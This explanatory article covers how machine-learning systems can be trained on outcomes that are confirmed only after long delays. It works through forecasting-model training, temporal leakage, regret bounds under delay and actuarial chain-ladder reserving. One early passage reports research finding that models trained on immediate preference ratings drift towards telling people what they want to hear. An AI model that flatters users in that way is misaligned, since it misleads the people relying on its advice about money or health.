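# Training on outputs whose correctness is revealed only after long delays

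## The problem of learning from results that arrive late

Feedback in machine learning is delayed when nobody can tell whether an output was right until long after the system produced it. A bank finds out months after granting a loan whether the borrower defaults. A card company confirms a fraud only when the dispute closes, and nobody can check a forecast until the date it covers. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) lists cases like these and uses the term "verification latency" for the gap between an output and its confirmed result. For advice on money, health or strategy, this gap tends to be months or years. Anyone who trains a system on such results therefore has many unresolved cases and must decide what, if anything, to learn from them.

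### How a model learns from feedback

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then train it on feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the feedback stage as a loop. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scorer gives the response a number (the "reward"), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the next batch of prompts. The scorer may be a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, or a mechanical check, such as whether a final answer matches the key or a piece of code passes its tests.

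Both kinds of score are available almost at once. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the ability to check a solution within seconds among the properties that make a task easy to train on. As a counterexample, it gives a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits to a population. Preference scores avoid the wait by measuring something other than the eventual result. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that raters compare replies on the spot, while the results that matter in personal advice, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, may take days, weeks or longer to show. They argue that a model trained on those ratings drifts towards telling people what they want to hear.

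If the score instead comes from the real result twelve months later, the training loop can still run in principle. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a delay of about a day, for models that forecast real events. The system stores each attempt in the evening. The following evening, it looks up what happened, fills in the reward and then updates the model. Even with this short delay, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled check, and the researchers discarded them.

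Lengthening the delay from a day to a year adds two further difficulties. One is that each score then applies to something an old version of the model wrote. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, compared training on correct answers from the model's current version with training on correct answers from its starting version. The two did about equally well early on, but answers from the current version gave clearly better results later, once the model had changed more. This comparison is not quite the same as a year's delay, but it suggests that outputs from an old version would be less useful for training.

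The other difficulty is drift, a change over time in the cases or in how they turn out that makes old data misleading. Prati and de Faria distinguish changes in the inputs, in how common each result is, and in the relation between inputs and results. For a financial adviser, these might be younger clients, more failures overall, and a new tax rule that makes the same recommendation to the same client turn out differently. After the tax change, a year-old result may no longer show whether a recommendation would work now, even if it was recorded accurately.

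### A running example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations a month, and 100 of each month's batch eventually fail. Of those failures, 20 are visible after one month, 50 after three, 80 after six and all 100 after twelve. No recommendation is certain to be a success until month 12, because it may still fail before then.

The final outcome is the result by which people judge an output once nothing more can change it; here it is failure or success as of month 12. An unfinished case is an output whose final outcome nobody knows yet, though part of it may be visible. Its age is the time since the model gave the output, and a cohort is the set of all outputs from the same period, which therefore share an age. The share developed, F(a), is the fraction of the final outcome that is visible by age a. In the example F(3) is 50/100, or 0.5. (Insurers use the inverse, 1/F(a), as a "development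 factor" that scales a visible total up to its final value.)

The easiest mistake is to count silence as success:

| Age in months | Failures visible | Share developed, F(a) | Failure rate if silence counts as success | False negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 2% | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.5 | 5% | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.8 | 8% | 20 |
| 12 | 100 | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |

At month 3 the method estimates a failure rate of 5%, but the true rate is 10%. The 50 failures still to come have false negative labels, which means the records show "nothing happened" for cases that will later fail. These cases are about one in nineteen of the 950 with no recorded failure, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest.

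Using only the confirmed cases does worse. Only failures can be confirmed early, so at month 3 the 50 confirmed cases are all failures, which gives a failure rate of 100%. According to Prati and de Faria, figures from confirmed cases merely lag behind if the delay is unrelated to the result, but if one kind of result arrives sooner, the confirmed cases contain too much of it and a correction fitted to them inherits the bias.

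Training mainly needs to know which recommendations are better than others, and a halved failure rate can distort that ranking because the error differs between cases. A three-month-old cohort seems twice as safe as a twelve-month-old one, although nothing has improved. Or suppose one kind of advice fails 10% of the time, always within three months, and another fails 15% of the time, always after six months. At month 3 their visible failure rates are 10% and zero. A model that trains on those figures will shift towards the worse advice because it fails later.

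How much an analyst can do about this depends on what the records contain. Under censoring, the analyst knows of a case, but its event has not happened yet. At month 3, for example, the analyst has a list of 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 have not failed so far. Under truncation, a case enters the data only once someone has reported its event. An analyst with only a complaints file sees 50 failures, with no trace of the other 950 recommendations and no sign that more failures will come. The file also makes failure look quicker than it is, because 20 of its 50 entries (40%) date from the first month, while the true share among all eventual failures is 20%. Prati and de Faria use "censoring" differently, for results that the system's own decisions hide, such as whether an applicant turned away by a bank would have repaid.

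### Silence, partial totals and reversals

In the running example, an unfinished case shows nothing until it fails. Some results never arrive, and an observer can't distinguish these cases from late ones. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) formally treats results that never arrive as labels with an infinite delay.

Other outcomes are amounts, and part of the amount is visible while the rest accumulates. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, spend in the seven days after clicking an advertisement, among clicks that led to at least one purchase. Immediate purchases made up only 40% of the final sum, and the share rose to a little over 60% after a day. A model that treated the early total as final would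 therefore predict far too little. Even so, a model that updated at every purchase, using uncorrected partial totals, ranked clicks better than one that waited the full seven days. It scored 0.8165 against 0.8055, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shopping habits on Taobao shift by the hour, so this is weak evidence about how fast a year-old medical result goes out of date, but it does show that training on recent, incomplete labels can work better than waiting for correct ones.

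The third possibility is that a result which seemed settled reverses. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at purchases that customers later return for a refund, sometimes weeks afterwards. Purchases still to come make the early count of successes too low, while refunds still to come make it too high. This is harder to handle than a total that can only rise, where the analyst at least knows that the current figure is not too high. With reversals, the error can go in either direction, and the share developed can exceed 1 before it reaches its final value. An investment that doubles in its first year and is worthless by its third behaves like this. The running example does not, because a failure there is permanent.

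### A different problem under a similar name

In reinforcement learning, which trains models on rewards, "delayed reward" often refers to a different problem, that of dividing a known score among the steps that led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this problem, called credit assignment, for language models. A model acting as an agent may take 10 to 100 or more turns over a task, searching, running tools and writing code, and receive one score at the end. Simple methods spread that score evenly, so one bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound steps after it. *TRACE* (2026) also concerns rewards that come at the end of a long sequence of actions. In all this work, the episode has finished and the score is known before credit is assigned.

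Until the result of a case is known, there is no credit to divide among the steps that led to it. A forty-message conversation about retirement planning poses both problems, since the result arrives late and credit for it must be divided among many messages, but a better way of dividing credit doesn't make the result arrive sooner. In practice, writers don't always separate the two problems. Anderson and colleagues call the difficulty of training for long-run well-being a credit-assignment problem, though much of the difficulty they describe is that nobody has measured the outcome.

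### Scoring forecasts and comparing answers

Much of the work on late results has models state probabilities, which requires a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best on average when the forecaster reports its actual estimate. Han and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared gap (p − z)² between the forecast p and the result z, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, so the reward is its negative. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, reward the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If an event has a true chance q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q, so neither exaggerating nor hedging improves the expected score. This guarantee holds only relative to the labels used for scoring. On the running example's final outcomes, a forecast of 10%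 failure has an expected score of 0.0900 and a forecast of 5% has 0.0925. Scoring the same forecasts at month 3, with silence counted as success, gives 0.0500 and 0.0475, so the rule favours the wrong forecast of 5%.

A reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the question was, so older methods train a second large model to estimate that. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization, which avoids the compute needed to train the second model. The model writes several answers to one question (64 in that project), and each answer gets a reward. The update depends on how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers score the same, the question contributes nothing to the update, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum*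 (2025) keeps only questions that draw at least one right and one wrong answer.

Turtel and colleagues apply the method to forecasts, with four per event, and subtract the average without dividing. Suppose this simpler version used Brier rewards, and the four forecasts gave a recommendation a 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% chance of failing. If the recommendation fails, the 40% forecast scores 0.32 above the group's average. But if the trainer scores it at month 3, before the failure is visible, the same forecast scores 0.11 below average, and the update moves the model in the wrong direction. All four forecasts can be scored against a single event because forecasting the event does not change it. Advice is harder to score this way because a client follows only one recommendation, and no amount of waiting will reveal what the other three would have led to.

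### What should be learned from an unfinished case?

The rival answers are these:

- Nothing yet: hold the case back until its final outcome is in, and accept that every lesson is old.
- Nothing from this case, but plenty from cases that closed long ago, provided the model sees only what people could have known at the time.
- Its projected final value, which insurers estimate for open claims from the way older cohorts developed.
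- Only that the event has not happened by the case's current age, which is how survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, treats it.
- A provisional label that advertising systems train on at once and then correct or reweight when late purchases come in.
- Whatever an early signal indicates, as when a doctor goes by blood pressure and does not wait for the stroke.
- The ending that a simulation supplies, as in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), where agents run simulated businesses that researchers can replay from a chosen day.
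- How good the reasoning was on the evidence available when the model gave its answer, whatever happens afterwards.

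## Waiting for final outcomes, or learning from cases already closed

The most cautious approach is to train on a case only after its final outcome is known. Its main advantage is that the labels are correct, apart from recording errors. Waiting avoids errors from modeling how failures build up over time. It doesn't require assuming that new cohorts will develop like old ones, as projecting unfinished cases does, or that an early signal will keep tracking the eventual result. Waiting also preserves the guarantee behind proper scoring rules, which premature labels break.

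A final outcome, such as an election result or a court ruling, also brings in new information and does not depend on the model giving the answer or the model grading it. When one language model grades another's answer, it usually works from the same facts as the answer, and Turtel and colleagues warn in *Future-as-Label* that such grades can pass on the judge's biases.

Trainers can get final outcomes by asking the model about the future and waiting, or by using closed cases and hiding the results from it.

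### Waiting for the answer

FutureWorld, the live system that Han and colleagues built, stores the model's forecasts one evening and scores them the next. Each day it gathers about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given date. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once in each before giving a probability. The system stores the searches, the pages they returned, and the final probability. A separate program for each source later looks up what happened. The training update excludes the text of the search results because the model did not write it.

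The researchers trained three small open models this way for eight days, saved a copy of each every evening, and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Later copies were generally more accurate, and they had lower calibration error, which is the gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had them when the models made their forecasts.

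The system's weak point is that it discards 35.65% of questions because it finds no answer to them. Some websites publish late, and some events are postponed or cancelled. The system checks only once, although Han and colleagues acknowledge that some answers would have appeared a few days later. For a separate daily benchmark, they wait two days, which raises the share of questions with an answer.

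Discarding these questions doesn't bias the average if they are a random sample, but otherwise the error could be large. Of 500 questions, about 178 would drop out, leaving 322. If 30% of the remaining events happened, the true rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 19% to 55%, depending on the missing answers.

If the wait grew from a day to a year, the first label would arrive after a year, and every later label would also be for a year-old output. Labels would then arrive at the same daily rate as with the one-day wait. In the running example, the model would give 12,000 recommendations before it learned from any of them.

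### Replaying closed cases

Replaying cases that have already closed removes the wait. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of news articles at a past date and used it to generate yes-or-no questions about later events. The model saw only articles from before that date and had to reason to a probability. A second language model, the "resolver", was kept fixed during training and read later articles to determine what had happened. It did not see the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but cannot favour one style of answer. The researchers discarded events that the resolver could not settle with confidence.

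The logarithmic reward penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. If an event happens, a forecast of 40% receives −0.92 and a forecast of 5% receives −3.00.

The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons from days to several weeks. All the events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training text ends. The test questions came from February 2025 onwards. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. An untrained model about seven times larger scored 0.211.

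In an earlier project, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting market on real events. A second round of training added 100,000 generated questions. For each market question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The best version combined seven forecasts per question and improved the Brier score from 0.215 before training to 0.190. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market's own prices scored 0.151.

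The update rule affected how extreme the forecasts were in that project. When the researchers divided each reward by its group's standard deviation, as DeepSeekMath does, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. A forecaster that exaggerates gets many small gains and a few heavy penalties, and the division shrinks the heavy penalties that would discourage it from exaggerating.

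Both of these projects gave the model its reading material. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the result. Training reduced the model's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question and its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market's prices still scored 0.189. Training clearly improved the model's calibration and its use of searches, but these results are weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

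These horizons are short. FutureWorld uses a one-day delay, *Future-as-Label* covers days to weeks, and Afifi and colleagues stop at 90 days, when half the failures in the running example would still be hidden. The results show that a model can learn from real outcomes, but they don't yet show that this works when each outcome takes a year or more, or when the output is advice rather than a forecast.

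### Cases that close early

Using only final outcomes can give very different data from using only resolved cases, though the two rules sound the same. In the running example, every case resolved by month 3 is a failure. The forecast with the highest probability of failure would earn the best reward on every case, so training would push the model towards always predicting failure. Adding older data makes this bias less obvious but doesn't remove it. If the trainer combines the 50 early failures with a complete twelve-month-old cohort, the data contain 150 failures among 1,050 cases, a rate of 14.3% when the true rate is 10%.

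Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that sets of old forecasting questions have the same flaw. A question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could resolve to "no" as soon as she died, but could not resolve to "yes" before 2026. A model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can therefore infer the answer without forecasting. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

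Selecting cases by when they were due to close, regardless of what has happened to them since, removes the bias. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now, and Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket study applied a similar rule to its test questions. In the running example, this means using every case from cohorts at least twelve months old and none from younger cohorts, even if a case is already a confirmed failure. The drawback is that all the training data are then at least a year old.

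Writing questions after the fact creates a related bias, because news articles mostly report things that happened. One generated question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

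### Later facts that leak into old questions

Replay also depends on hiding everything that happened after the forecast date, which is difficult with search engines. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo" among pages from January to September 2024 and found one, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned articles about American elections, a connection few people would have made before the Capitol riot of January 2021.

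Afifi and colleagues therefore put three filters between their model and the web: a list of blocked sites, a date check, and a language model that checks whether each result reveals something from after the cutoff. Searching only a fixed archive, as *Future-as-Label* does with its news collection, avoids some of these problems but still relies on correct publication dates.

The model's own memory is harder to filter. The knowledge cutoffs that developers publish can be wrong by months. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It normally answered that it had no record of a meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November, though it may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Telling a model to ignore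 what it learned later also fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably date their own knowledge.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's scores a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the forecast towards the actual result. If a model would give an event 10% without the leak and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.81. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, cuts the score to about 0.20, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. In general, a pull of strength w removes a share w(2 − w) of the error. Training on these scores would reward the model for remembering past results, which won't help it judge future cases.

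The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, which the check would have wrongly flagged as a leak. More data would not fix this, because models also legitimately know less about events further past their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie propose looking instead for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier.

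### Old models and old lessons

To replay a case without leaks, the trainer needs a model whose training text ends before the question's date, and the final outcome must already be known. Training on a case that takes a year to resolve therefore can't begin until the model's knowledge is at least a year out of date. For a five-year investment, it must be at least five years out of date. The trainer could use questions from shortly before the cutoff whose results came after it, but the model would then have seen part of the intervening period, making the task easier than the real one.

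Training also shortens the forecasting horizon, because the model learns what happened in each event as well as how to forecast. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues found that a second pass through the questions led to severe overfitting because the model had in effect learned the future, so they made only one pass, in date order. Paleka and colleagues object that date order teaches only short-range forecasting. By the time the model reaches a question about June, it has already learned the results from May, even if the question asks for a forecast made in January.

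Tests by Zhang and Stadie give a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses as it goes out of date. For the four models that failed the leak check, the advantage over the crowd's forecasts was larger on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. For comparison, the total gain from training in *Future-as-Label* was 0.068, though that was on different questions and not measured against a crowd. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to fading knowledge. But the gaps shrank together when they compared all five models over one common period, so some of the difference may come from a change in the questions.

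Web search can supply facts that a model lacks, but it is less effective at correcting outdated lessons the model has learned. A model may retrieve a new tax rule and still recommend what worked under the old one. Researchers have measured the value of fresh training data mainly in advertising, where behaviour changes much faster than in medicine or pensions.

### What a delay costs in theory

Online learning, the theory of learners that make repeated decisions and get feedback as they go, offers a more general estimate of the effect of delay. It measures performance by regret, which is how much worse the learner does in total than the best single option would have done. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds a limited amount to the regret if each option has a fixed success rate, but multiplies the regret if the results can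 follow any pattern, even one that an opponent chose.

The extra loss from the delay is at most the number of outstanding results for each inferior option, times how much worse that option is. Suppose the model in the running example can give two kinds of advice, one failing 10% of the time and the other 15%. It gives 12,000 recommendations before the first month's cohort closes. At worst, all of them are the inferior kind, causing 12,000 × 0.05 = 600 extra failures. The limit is the same whether the model then runs for two years or twenty, so on this account waiting does most of its harm at the start.

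Joulani and colleagues handle the harder setting by rotating through several copies of the learner. With a delay of d rounds, they use d + 1 copies, so each copy receives feedback on its last turn before its next one. But each copy sees only a small part of the data, which increases regret. If regret grows with √T over T rounds without delay, it grows with √((d + 1)T) with delay. For monthly decisions with a twelve-month delay, regret is √13, or about 3.6, times as large.

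Later work reduced the regret that delay adds. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) covers learners that see results only for the options they choose. With K options, the best achievable regret is of order √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithms, while running copies gives √((d + 1)KT). For ten options and a delay of twelve rounds, delay multiplies the regret bound by about 1.5 instead of 3.6. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, studied problems where decisions vary continuously. They separated the regret into a part that exists without delay and a part caused by delay, which grows with the square root of the total delay. If every round has delay d, the second part is about √(dT), so the average regret it adds per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

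All of these results compare the learner with a single fixed option, which is a poor standard if the best option keeps changing. In *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead compare it with a sequence of options that can change over time. Their best algorithm has regret of order √(dT(P + 1)), where d is now the longest delay and P measures how far the best decision moves in total, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If decisions are made monthly for ten years, with a delay of twelve months and nine complete changes in the best decision, the bound is √(12 × 120 × 10) = 120, ignoring constants. That equals the number of rounds, so a learner could stay within the bound without improving at all. Feedback that takes a year may therefore be useless if the right advice changes completely about once a year.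 Real changes are seldom so complete, but the example shows why drift is a more serious objection to waiting than the delay alone.

Results that arrive at different speeds cause a further problem. Joulani and colleagues assume that the delay is unrelated to the result. This holds if a trainer keeps every case for twelve months, because every result then has the same delay, but not if the trainer uses results as they come in. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, show that when delay and result are related, the average of the observed results can be too high for one option and too low for another, so that the worse one looks better. The added loss in their analysis grows with the median delay if delay and result are unrelated, but depends on how long nearly all the results take if they are related. For two options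 that differ by five percentage points, their formula uses the time until 98.75% of the results are in.

Sometimes no method can make up for missing outcomes. Suppose that, for each of two kinds of advice, 5% of clients never report back, and the visible results are identical. If the missing clients all did well under one kind and badly under the other, the true success rates differ by five points, but the records don't show it. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that every learner can keep losing at a constant rate forever when the missing share is as large as the difference between the options.

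Below that limit, however, Han's method can learn without waiting for every result. It counts each missing result as a success and checks whether an option still looks worse, so only failures that have not yet appeared can distort the comparison. Suppose failures appear at the same pace for both kinds of advice in the running example. By month 6, the worse kind has a visible failure rate of 12%, already above the better kind's final rate of 10%. With enough cases to rule out chance, the trainer could tell them apart six months before any success is certain.

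Waiting therefore discards usable information, and Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, offers a way to estimate how much. The method measures the share of uncertainty about the labels that the records remove, counting the absence of a reported failure as well as confirmed results. At month 3 of the running example, only 5% of the cases have a label. But a case that has not failed by then has a 5.3% chance of failing later, down from 10% at the start. By Gaikwad's formula, the records at that point contain about 40% of the information that complete labels would give, rising to about 70% by month 6. These figures assume that the trainer knows how quickly failures normally appear, and Gaikwad leaves open whether a learner can use all of this information when one result is much rarer than the other.

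## Projecting unfinished insurance claims to their final cost

Insurers have had to use unfinished cases for decades because they must set next year's prices and publish this year's accounts while many claims are still open. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010) describes how underestimating those claims can threaten an insurer's survival. The insurer believes its past policies will cost it less than they actually will, so it cuts its prices and attracts more customers, and the new premiums then fail to cover the new claims. Training a model to treat cases with no reported failure yet as successes is much the same mistake.

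Actuaries estimate the final cost of an unfinished cohort of claims by scaling up its costs so far, using older cohorts as a guide. A cohort is usually an accident year, meaning all claims from accidents in one calendar year. An insurer's reserve is the money it sets aside for costs still to come.

### Why claims arrive late and keep growing

Friedland follows a single car-insurance claim from start to finish. The accident happened on 15 November 2008, but the insurer didn't hear about it until 20 February 2009. A claims adjuster put the cost at $15,000, and by September the figure had risen to $32,000. The insurer closed the claim in March 2010 after paying $26,000, just over half of the eventual cost. It reopened the claim ten months later, in January 2011, and finally closed it in March 2012 at a total of $49,000, including legal costs.

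At the end of 2008, this accident had already happened but was not in the insurer's records. Actuaries call such a claim "incurred but not reported". A year later the claim was on file, but at too low a figure. Actuaries call the later increase "incurred but not enough reported". In their 1972 paper *The Actuary and IBNR*, Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued that a reserve should cover both, since the insurer owes the money either way. In the running example only late reporting matters, because every failure counts the same however bad it is. If the trainer measured how much money each client lost, later increases in the reported loss would matter too.

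The delay depends on the type of insurance and on what the insurer counts. Insurers usually know the final cost of damage to cars within a year or two, while injury and liability claims can take decades. In Friedland's figures for American private car insurance, after twelve months payments amount to 42% of the final cost, and payments plus adjusters' estimates for open claims amount to 77%. For commercial vehicles, the two shares are 22% and 59%. The same cohort can therefore have two values of F(a), the share developed, depending on whether the insurer counts those estimates.

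### The chain-ladder method

Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*, call the chain ladder the most widely used reserving method outside life insurance. The method requires only a triangle of past totals. The triangle below contains invented figures from Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in thousands of dollars, as an insurer would have seen them at the end of 1971. Each total covers all claims reported so far.

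| Accident year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 2,500 | 3,650 | 4,200 | 4,325 | 4,335 | 4,330 |
| 1967 | 2,150 | 3,225 | 3,775 | 3,965 | 3,960 | |
| 1968 | 3,250 | 4,500 | 5,050 | 5,150 | | |
| 1969 | 3,700 | 5,200 | 5,775 | | | |
| 1970 | 3,300 | 4,800 | | | | |
| 1971 | 4,250 | | | | | |

The blank cells are future totals. To fill them in, the actuary first calculates link ratios. A link ratio is a cohort's total at one age divided by its total a year earlier. The total for claims from 1970 grew from 3,300 to 4,800 in the second year, so the link ratio is 1.455. The other four cohorts with two years of data have ratios between 1.385 and 1.500 for the same step.

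The actuary then averages the ratios for each step. Bornhuetter and Ferguson take the latest three cohorts and divide the sum of the later totals by the sum of the earlier ones:

(4,500 + 5,200 + 4,800) / (3,250 + 3,700 + 3,300) = 14,500 / 10,250 = 1.415

This is a volume-weighted average, so a cohort with twice the claims counts twice as much. The same calculation gives 1.130 for the step from year 2 to year 3 and 1.032 from year 3 to year 4. After year 4 the totals barely change, so the remaining factors are 1.000.

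Multiplying the factors for all the remaining steps gives the development factor to the end. For the 1971 cohort this is 1.415 × 1.130 × 1.032 = 1.650, so about 61% of its final cost is visible.

| Accident year | Visible | Factor to the end | Share developed | Projected final cost | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5,775 | 1.032 | 0.969 | 5,960 | 185 |
| 1970 | 4,800 | 1.166 | 0.858 | 5,597 | 797 |
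| 1971 | 4,250 | 1.650 | 0.606 | 7,013 | 2,763 |

The insurer should expect another 3,745, or about $3.7 million, and nearly three quarters of that will come from the youngest cohort.

In the running example, visible failures grow from 20 to 50, 80 and 100, so the link ratios are 2.5, 1.6 and 1.25. Their product is 5, the inverse of the 0.2 share developed at month 1. A trainer who sees 50 failures at month 3 can multiply by 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 and project 100, nine months before the cohort closes. The trainer cannot tell from this projection which of the other 950 recommendations will fail.

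A triangle has no data on what happens after its oldest cohort's current age. If costs are still growing at that point, the actuary applies a tail factor, a final multiplier for everything beyond the data. In the table above it is 1.000. For one insurer's payments on injury claims, Friedland uses 1.010 after eleven years. A slight error in such a small factor does little harm. But if an adviser model has been in use for two years and its advice takes five years to judge, all the development in years three to five is tail and must be estimated from other data or by judgement.

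### Mack's assumptions and standard error

The chain ladder began as a rule of arithmetic, with no stated model of how claims behave. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, worked out what has to be true for the rule to make sense. Write C(i, k) for the visible total of cohort i at age k. He makes two assumptions about moments, meaning the average and variance of the next total, and one about the cohorts:

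- The expected next total is the current total times a factor that is the same for all cohorts: E[C(i, k+1)] = f(k) × C(i, k), given the cohort's history so far.
- The variance of the next total is proportional to the current total: Var[C(i, k+1)] = σ²(k) × C(i, k), given the same history.
- Different cohorts are independent.

The assumption about averages is strong. It implies that only a cohort's latest total matters, regardless of how it was reached, and that a cohort with an unusually bad start will have proportionally more claims later. Mack proves that if this assumption holds and the cohorts are independent, the projection is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average.

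The variance assumption explains the volume-weighted average. It implies that link ratios vary less in large cohorts than in small ones. As Grove and Marais (2026), in *A Multiplicative Loss Function for Chain Ladder*, set out, the best fit then gives each ratio a weight equal to the total it started from, which is the same as dividing one sum by the other. (They prefer a geometric average, which predicted somewhat better on 362 sets of American claims data.)

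Cohorts are no longer independent when something affects every open cohort in the same calendar year. Mack's example is a major change in how the insurer handles claims. A market crash would have the same effect on financial advice, because recommendations from last month and last year would start to fail together.

Mack's standard error measures how far the final cost is likely to be from the projection, given the data so far. It is the square root of an estimated average squared error, which has two parts. One is the random variation in future claims, which would remain even if the actuary knew the true factors. The other is the error from estimating the factors with a limited number of past cohorts.

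He applied the formula to two triangles. In the more regular one, which had ten accident years, the total reserve was 18.7 million with a standard error of 13%. The youngest cohort alone had a reserve of 4.6 million and a standard error of 29%. The total has a smaller percentage error because errors in different cohorts partly cancel, although they can't cancel fully when all the projections share the same factors.

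The other triangle, from mortgage guarantee insurance, was much less stable. The youngest cohort had only 13,121 in visible claims, and the chain ladder multiplied this by about 127 to project a final cost of 1.66 million. The standard error was 133% of the reserve, so the projection was of little use to the insurer.

Mack warns that the standard error leaves out the chance that the model is wrong or that future claims will develop differently from past ones. So a small standard error is reassuring only if the old pattern still holds. The calculation also originally assumed that the triangle was complete. In *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, Mack later showed how to include a tail factor.

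### Adding a prior expectation

The chain ladder is least reliable for young cohorts because it multiplies a small total by a large factor. In Friedland's injury claims, the insurer had paid $3.4 million on its latest cohort after twelve months, and multiplying by a factor of 22 gave a projected final cost of $75.0 million. Including the adjusters' estimates for open claims raised the starting total to $18.6 million and lowered the factor to 2.55, for a projected final cost of $47.5 million. The two projections differ by $27.5 million for the same accidents. For the whole American private car insurance industry, where early totals are larger and steadier, the two projections differed by only about 3%.

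Bornhuetter and Ferguson avoid the large multiplier. They start with a prior, the final total that the actuary expected before seeing any of the cohort's claims, and use the triangle only to estimate how much of it is still to come:

final = visible + prior × (1 − F)

Suppose a trainer expected 80 failures from each cohort in the running example. At month 3, 50 failures are visible and half the total should still be hidden, so the estimate is 50 + 80 × 0.5 = 90. The chain ladder gives the correct figure, 100. The estimate of 90 is too low because the trainer's prior of 80 was too low.

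The formula is also a weighted average. The visible total equals F × (visible / F), and visible / F is the chain-ladder projection, so:

final = F × chain ladder + (1 − F) × prior

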